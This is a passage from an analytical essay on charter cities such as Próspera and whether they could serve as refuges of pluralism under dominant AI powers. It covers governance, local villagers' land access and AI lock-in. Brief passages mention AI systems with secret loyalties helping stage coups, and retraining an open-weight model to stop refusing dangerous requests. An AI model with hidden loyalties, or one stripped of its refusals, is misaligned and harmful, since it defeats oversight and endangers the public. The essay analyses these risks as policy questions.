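All the variety depends on UniGov, even though it does little. If a few AI powers dominated, only they would be strong enough to do its job, and unlike the wizard they have interests of their own. Alexander did not think the scheme was practical, since no large empty frontier is left. He put more hope in subcultures and online groups, whose members can live largely by their own norms without moving.

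Supporters also claim that everyone else would learn from rival communities. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* treats finding or founding a utopia as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which school system or drug policy works best. Other towns can copy a rule that works, and a bad rule mostly hurts the town that tries it.

China tested its market reforms in Shenzhen, but the rest of the country benefited by becoming more like Shenzhen, which reduced variety. A city whose residents chose to move there is also hard to learn from, because its success could be due to the people or to the rules. Brimen reports that Próspera's school has 53 students, too few to say much about what would work in Honduras's public schools.

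### Refuges and lock-in

Losing variety would be much worse if the loss were permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work humans can, would make permanent loss possible. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors reinterpreted their wishes. An institution run by AI could store many digital copies of a detailed statement of its goals, compare them to correct errors, and consult the original AI system about new situations. If most of the world's economic and military power agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

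Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, have since looked at how a few actors could gain that much power. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes a worry of Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that whoever reaches the resources of space first may keep them. More recently, Forethought has discussed whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, since it could have about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help someone stage a coup and set up a totalitarian regime, including through AI systems with secret loyalties.

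This work concerns great powers and AI companies, so applying it to charter cities and seasteads is an inference. A community outside a lock-in could preserve other ideas and practices, and show later generations that people can live differently. But a coalition with most of the world's power and the will to stop every challenger would be unlikely to overlook a town on Roatán.

Refuges would be more useful against a milder lock-in, in which people everywhere rely on the same few AI systems and gradually come to live alike without anyone intending it. Even then, a refuge would need to limit its reliance on those systems, but most new cities would import them, along with any secret loyalties the models had.

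Goldstein and Salib think that writers on lock-in underestimate ordinary institutions. Marx predicted a crisis by projecting the trends of early industrial capitalism, but markets and democratic governments adapted. Standard Oil had an enormous early lead, yet the American government broke it up, and no successor dominates the world's oil. Goldstein and Salib would therefore rely on markets and democracy even in a future with advanced AI and space settlement. They imagine planets that largely govern themselves within a federation whose common rules weaken as it grows, which would leave plenty of room for variety.

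Goldstein and Salib's example of Standard Oil is more reassuring about rich companies than about governments, because Standard Oil had no army and did not control the government that broke it up. Their argument also applies better to the United States than to China, which has no competitive elections. Still, if they are right, someone who cares about variety would probably do more good by defending democracy in a large country than by founding a small one.

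### Exit for investors, less democracy for others

The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) that zones let investors opt out of democracy while everyone else loses a say. He traces the idea through free-market thinkers who admired colonial Hong Kong, where people had economic freedom but could not elect their government. He also discusses Ciskei, one of the nominally independent "homelands" to which apartheid South Africa assigned Black people. Libertarians praised its low taxes and light regulation in the 1980s, while its security forces repressed trade unionists. Slobodian emphasizes that governments create zones and use them for their own purposes, so zones don't escape the state.

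Critics make a similar case against Próspera. The Intercept's *Honduras Ratchets Up Battle With Crypto-Libertarian Investors, Rejects World Bank Court* quotes a complaint from Elizabeth Warren and Lloyd Doggett, two Democrats in the US Congress, about Próspera's council. The company appoints 44 per cent of the members, and landowners elect another 22 per cent, with votes in proportion to their land.

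Próspera replies that this arrangement is transitional. For now, landowners fill two of the nine seats, with one vote per square metre, and residents have the right to fill two others, with one vote per person. Once the zone is densely populated, residents will take over the landowners' seats. They will also nominate the Technical Secretary, who holds another seat, giving them a say over five of the nine. Every resident has signed an agreement accepting the system, which few citizens of any country have done.

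So far residents have little of this power. Próspera ZEDE's list of council members has four company representatives, two landowner representatives and the Technical Secretary. The two vacant seats are presumably the residents'. According to Brimen, residents can nominate the Technical Secretary once there are 1,000 of them, and can repeal any rule by direct vote once there are 10,000. The number of physical residents rose from 79 in August 2024 to 255 in March 2026. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass 1,000 around the start of 2028. Whether residents then chose the Technical Secretary would be a good test of the promise.

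Próspera's residents cannot amend its charter by referendum until after 2054. Investors like this, but it also locks in the rules on a small scale. Someone who moved there to avoid rules made by others would live for decades under a charter that a company designed.

A better reply to Slobodian is that the democracy people give up often works poorly. Tenants in Ciudad Morazán gave up a local vote but got streets without gangs, which elected governments had failed to provide. This answers the objection for people who chose to move in, but Slobodian is more concerned about those who did not.

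Those other Hondurans did have a vote, and the government they elected repealed the ZEDE law. Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told The Intercept that this "should have been the end of the story". Supporters can reply that an elected Congress also passed the law, with 102 of 128 votes, and that governments often bind their successors, for example by borrowing money. But repaying a loan only costs the next government money, while a ZEDE takes away much of its power to govern part of the country for 50 years. It seems fair to expect Honduras to compensate people who relied on its promise, and much harder to justify making its voters keep the zone.

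### Crawfish Rock

Próspera's neighbours already had a distinctive way of life. VICE's *Foreign Investors Are Building a ‘Hong Kong of the Caribbean’* describes Crawfish Rock as a fishing village of English-speaking Black islanders who live off the land and the sea, in unfenced houses on stilts. Some reports call the villagers Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, but Hasemann Lara, in *Tragedy and Speculation in Honduras*, identifies them as Black English-speakers, a separate Honduran ethnic group.

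Villagers told the anthropologist Hasemann Lara, who interviewed them between April and July 2022, that fences and patrols were making it harder to fish, hunt, collect crabs and process cashew nuts. Ernesto, a man in his twenties, expected developers to push everyone out and build homes with sea views and a "tennis court for Americans". Hasemann Lara thought this was speculation until he drove through Pristine Bay, a golf resort now part of the zone, and saw hills that developers had turned into lawns.

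The company disputes the villagers' complaint that nobody consulted them, saying it informed them in June 2019 and citing a document that residents signed. Common Dreams (2025) counts 49 signatures and quotes the document's description of the zone as a "real estate and community development project". In the version reposted by IRTF Cleveland, an American solidarity group, a couple of dozen residents signed a document that used the word "ZEDE" without explaining it. Either way, the document came too late to count as consultation about whether to create the zone, because CAMP had approved it 18 months earlier.

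Próspera has grown to about 3 per cent of the island, according to Perdomo's *ZEDE Próspera*. Ariel Webster, a 74-year-old fisherman, told her that "one cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar".

Próspera responds that it has acquired all its land through voluntary transactions and will never expand by expropriation. It cites a September 2022 confirmation from Honduras's judiciary that no ZEDE had expropriated land, and one a month later from a government human rights office that the zones had not violated human rights. Both are useful evidence because they came while Castro's government, which opposed the ZEDEs, was in power. But villagers who hunted on a hill or walked across it without owning it could lose access even if every sale was voluntary.

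Próspera also has a statute to protect the coral reef, and any resident or e-resident can enforce it. Limited e-residency is free, so a fisherman could perhaps use this right, but he would first have to sign an agreement accepting the authority of a zone he may oppose.

These problems began before Próspera, and the Honduran state has not been a reliable protector. One fisherman told Hasemann Lara that a private conservation group was already stopping him from fishing in the 1980s. El Faro's *Under Xiomara Castro, Honduran Garifunas Receive JOH-Style Military Eviction* reports that in 2022, with Castro in office, soldiers violently evicted Garífuna people from land at Punta Gorda, a few miles from the zone.

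CriptoNoticias found the village split between people who defend Próspera for the benefits they receive and people who fear for their land. Próspera's minimum wage is 10 to 25 per cent above the national one. Próspera says it has created nearly 4,000 jobs for Hondurans, but its *e-Gov Portal* shows 950 active jobs. The larger number may include finished construction work, so 950 is the better guide to how many people now work there.

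Supporters also cite polls. Gallup asked 1,222 Hondurans in early 2022 what had driven the vote for Castro, and only 3 per cent named opposition to the ZEDEs. This shows that most people cared more about something else, such as jobs or corruption, not that they liked the zones. A national poll also gives almost no information about opinion in a village of a few hundred people.

OFRANEH, a Garífuna organisation, reported that in December 2023 armed men broke into a meeting where residents were discussing complaints against Próspera and attacked Vanessa Cárdenas, a prominent opponent. IRTF Cleveland, which passed on the report, does not identify the attackers. Intimidation could keep people on either side from speaking openly, so an independent, anonymous survey of the village would be better evidence than either side's testimonials. It should ask about access to the coast and hills as well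 as jobs.

### How many people could move?

About 400 people live on site in Próspera and Ciudad Morazán combined, roughly one in 20 million of the world's population. If Próspera's first phase, Ciudad Morazán and Freedom Ship all reached their planned sizes, they would house 150,000 people, about one in 55,000.

Prices range from $120 a month for a house in Morazán to perhaps $44,000 a year at sea. For most people, though, leaving family, friends and work is a bigger obstacle than the price. Alexander noticed that few Americans who dislike their government move to Canada, and that few move between states for political reasons, even though that takes only a car and a new lease.

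The Free State Project asked libertarians to move to New Hampshire. About 20,000 had pledged to go by 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. If fewer than a third of those who pledged moved within their own country, a remote island under contested law will probably attract very few people.

A small refuge can still matter as an example. Rhode Island had only about 2,000 colonists when its 1663 charter guaranteed religious freedom, more than a century before the First Amendment did so for the United States. But the charter came from the English king, who also protected the colony.

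A new city with enough housing and open admissions would provide better evidence. If people on ordinary incomes applied in large numbers, said they were coming for its rules, and were still there five years later, the critics would be wrong about whom these places serve. Gelephu could provide such evidence in the 2030s if Bhutan lets enough foreigners settle there.

### What would a pole tolerate?

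A small jurisdiction within reach of an AI power can last only as long as that power tolerates it. The differences that survive may therefore be the ones the AI power doesn't care about, such as Hong Kong's low taxes. When Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence secrets in 2013, he fled first to Hong Kong, but Russia, a nuclear power, gave him lasting asylum.

But the AI powers do not care about every difference in how people live. The United States has about 400,000 Amish, who avoid much modern technology and usually take their children out of school at about 14, a practice the Supreme Court protected in 1972. The Amish have no charter of their own, yet they live far more differently from other Americans than Próspera's residents do.

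Much of what Nozick and Alexander wanted to protect, such as religion, family life and education, could probably survive in a refuge that a pole tolerated. Political dissidents and independent military power would have much worse prospects. Poles could also become less tolerant if AI made it cheap to monitor places that, like Sealand, have so far been too small to bother with.

The best evidence would be a clear case in which a pole publicly demanded that a small polity hand over a dissident or its residents' data, and the polity refused. If the polity still had its trade, payments and visas a few years later, that would suggest refuges can differ on things that matter to a pole, whereas small polities giving in every time would suggest the opposite.

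### Refuge or outpost?

Próspera is in many ways an American project. Brimen describes it as a test of whether "American institutional architecture can be exported", and its civil and commercial code draws heavily on American model codes. Its most reliable legal protection is a trade agreement with the United States. According to The Intercept, Castro's government repealed the ZEDE law despite intense pressure from both American parties to keep the zones. *Engines of Prosperity*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank on security policy, argues for the zones. Even IRTF Cleveland, which supports the zone's opponents, asked the American embassy to bring the two sides together.

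The role of famous technology investors is less clear. Próspera denies that Peter Thiel, Sam Altman or Marc Andreessen founded or backed it, although Tercera Información and others link Thiel and Altman to its venture funds. Próspera's evidence is that no investor with more than 5 per cent has any known or suspected affiliation with the three men. The company keeps its investors' names private, so any of the three could still hold a smaller stake through a fund.

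An outpost of one power can still be a refuge from another. Under British rule, Hong Kong took in hundreds of thousands of people from mainland China. Próspera's American connections might similarly help someone escaping Chinese censorship, but they would make it a poor choice for someone trying to get away from American power.

A full list of Próspera's shareholders would help to settle how far technology investors control the zone, but its behavior in a conflict with Washington would reveal more. If the United States sanctioned a company there, continuing to serve it would be a sign of the zone's real independence, while cutting it off without an order from Honduras would mean the zone was acting as an American outpost.

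### Havens from AI safety rules

Zones could also attract AI developers who want to avoid safety rules, which would give the dominant AI powers a good reason to close them. In Próspera, firms in regulated industries can already choose among the rules of 36 countries, and other businesses mostly face liability after harm occurs. The zone's law bans conduct likely to cause injury, allows triple damages, and can make owners pay from their own money.

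These rules are strict for ordinary accidents, but they wouldn't deter a catastrophe. If a company and its owners have $10 million between them, they can lose no more than that, whether they cause $10 million of harm or $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, but Próspera requires it only in certain industries, and an insurer might refuse to cover such a risk.

A developer of frontier models could not easily hide in a small zone, because it would need well over 100,000 chips, which the United States could withhold. Smaller projects are a more realistic danger. A few hundred chips would be enough to retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This would be especially worrying in a zone with permissive medical rules if the model knew a lot about biology.

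Governments have closed havens without using much force. In 1967 Britain made it a crime for its citizens to work for, supply or advertise on offshore pirate radio stations, and most of the stations soon shut down. Governments have also arrested offenders in a zone without closing it. The Golden Triangle zone in Laos, which a Chinese casino operator runs, became a centre for online fraud, and in 2024 Lao and Chinese police arrested hundreds of people there.

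Supporters of pluralism can reasonably reply that their theory never included a right to endanger outsiders. Alexander's UniGov uses its army against communities whose pollution harms others, and a dangerous AI model could do much more harm than pollution. A new city could adopt the stricter of the American and Chinese AI safety rules and invite inspectors from both countries. Unless it was founded to build dangerous AI, it would lose very little of what made it different.

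But the poles would write the rules, and they could define safety broadly enough to forbid independence that was merely inconvenient to them, such as a city running an open-weight model on its own servers. The first thing to watch is whether AI companies move to zones when their home governments tighten the rules. If they do, the next is whether the poles stop only the companies, as the police did in Laos, or also shut down the towns around them.
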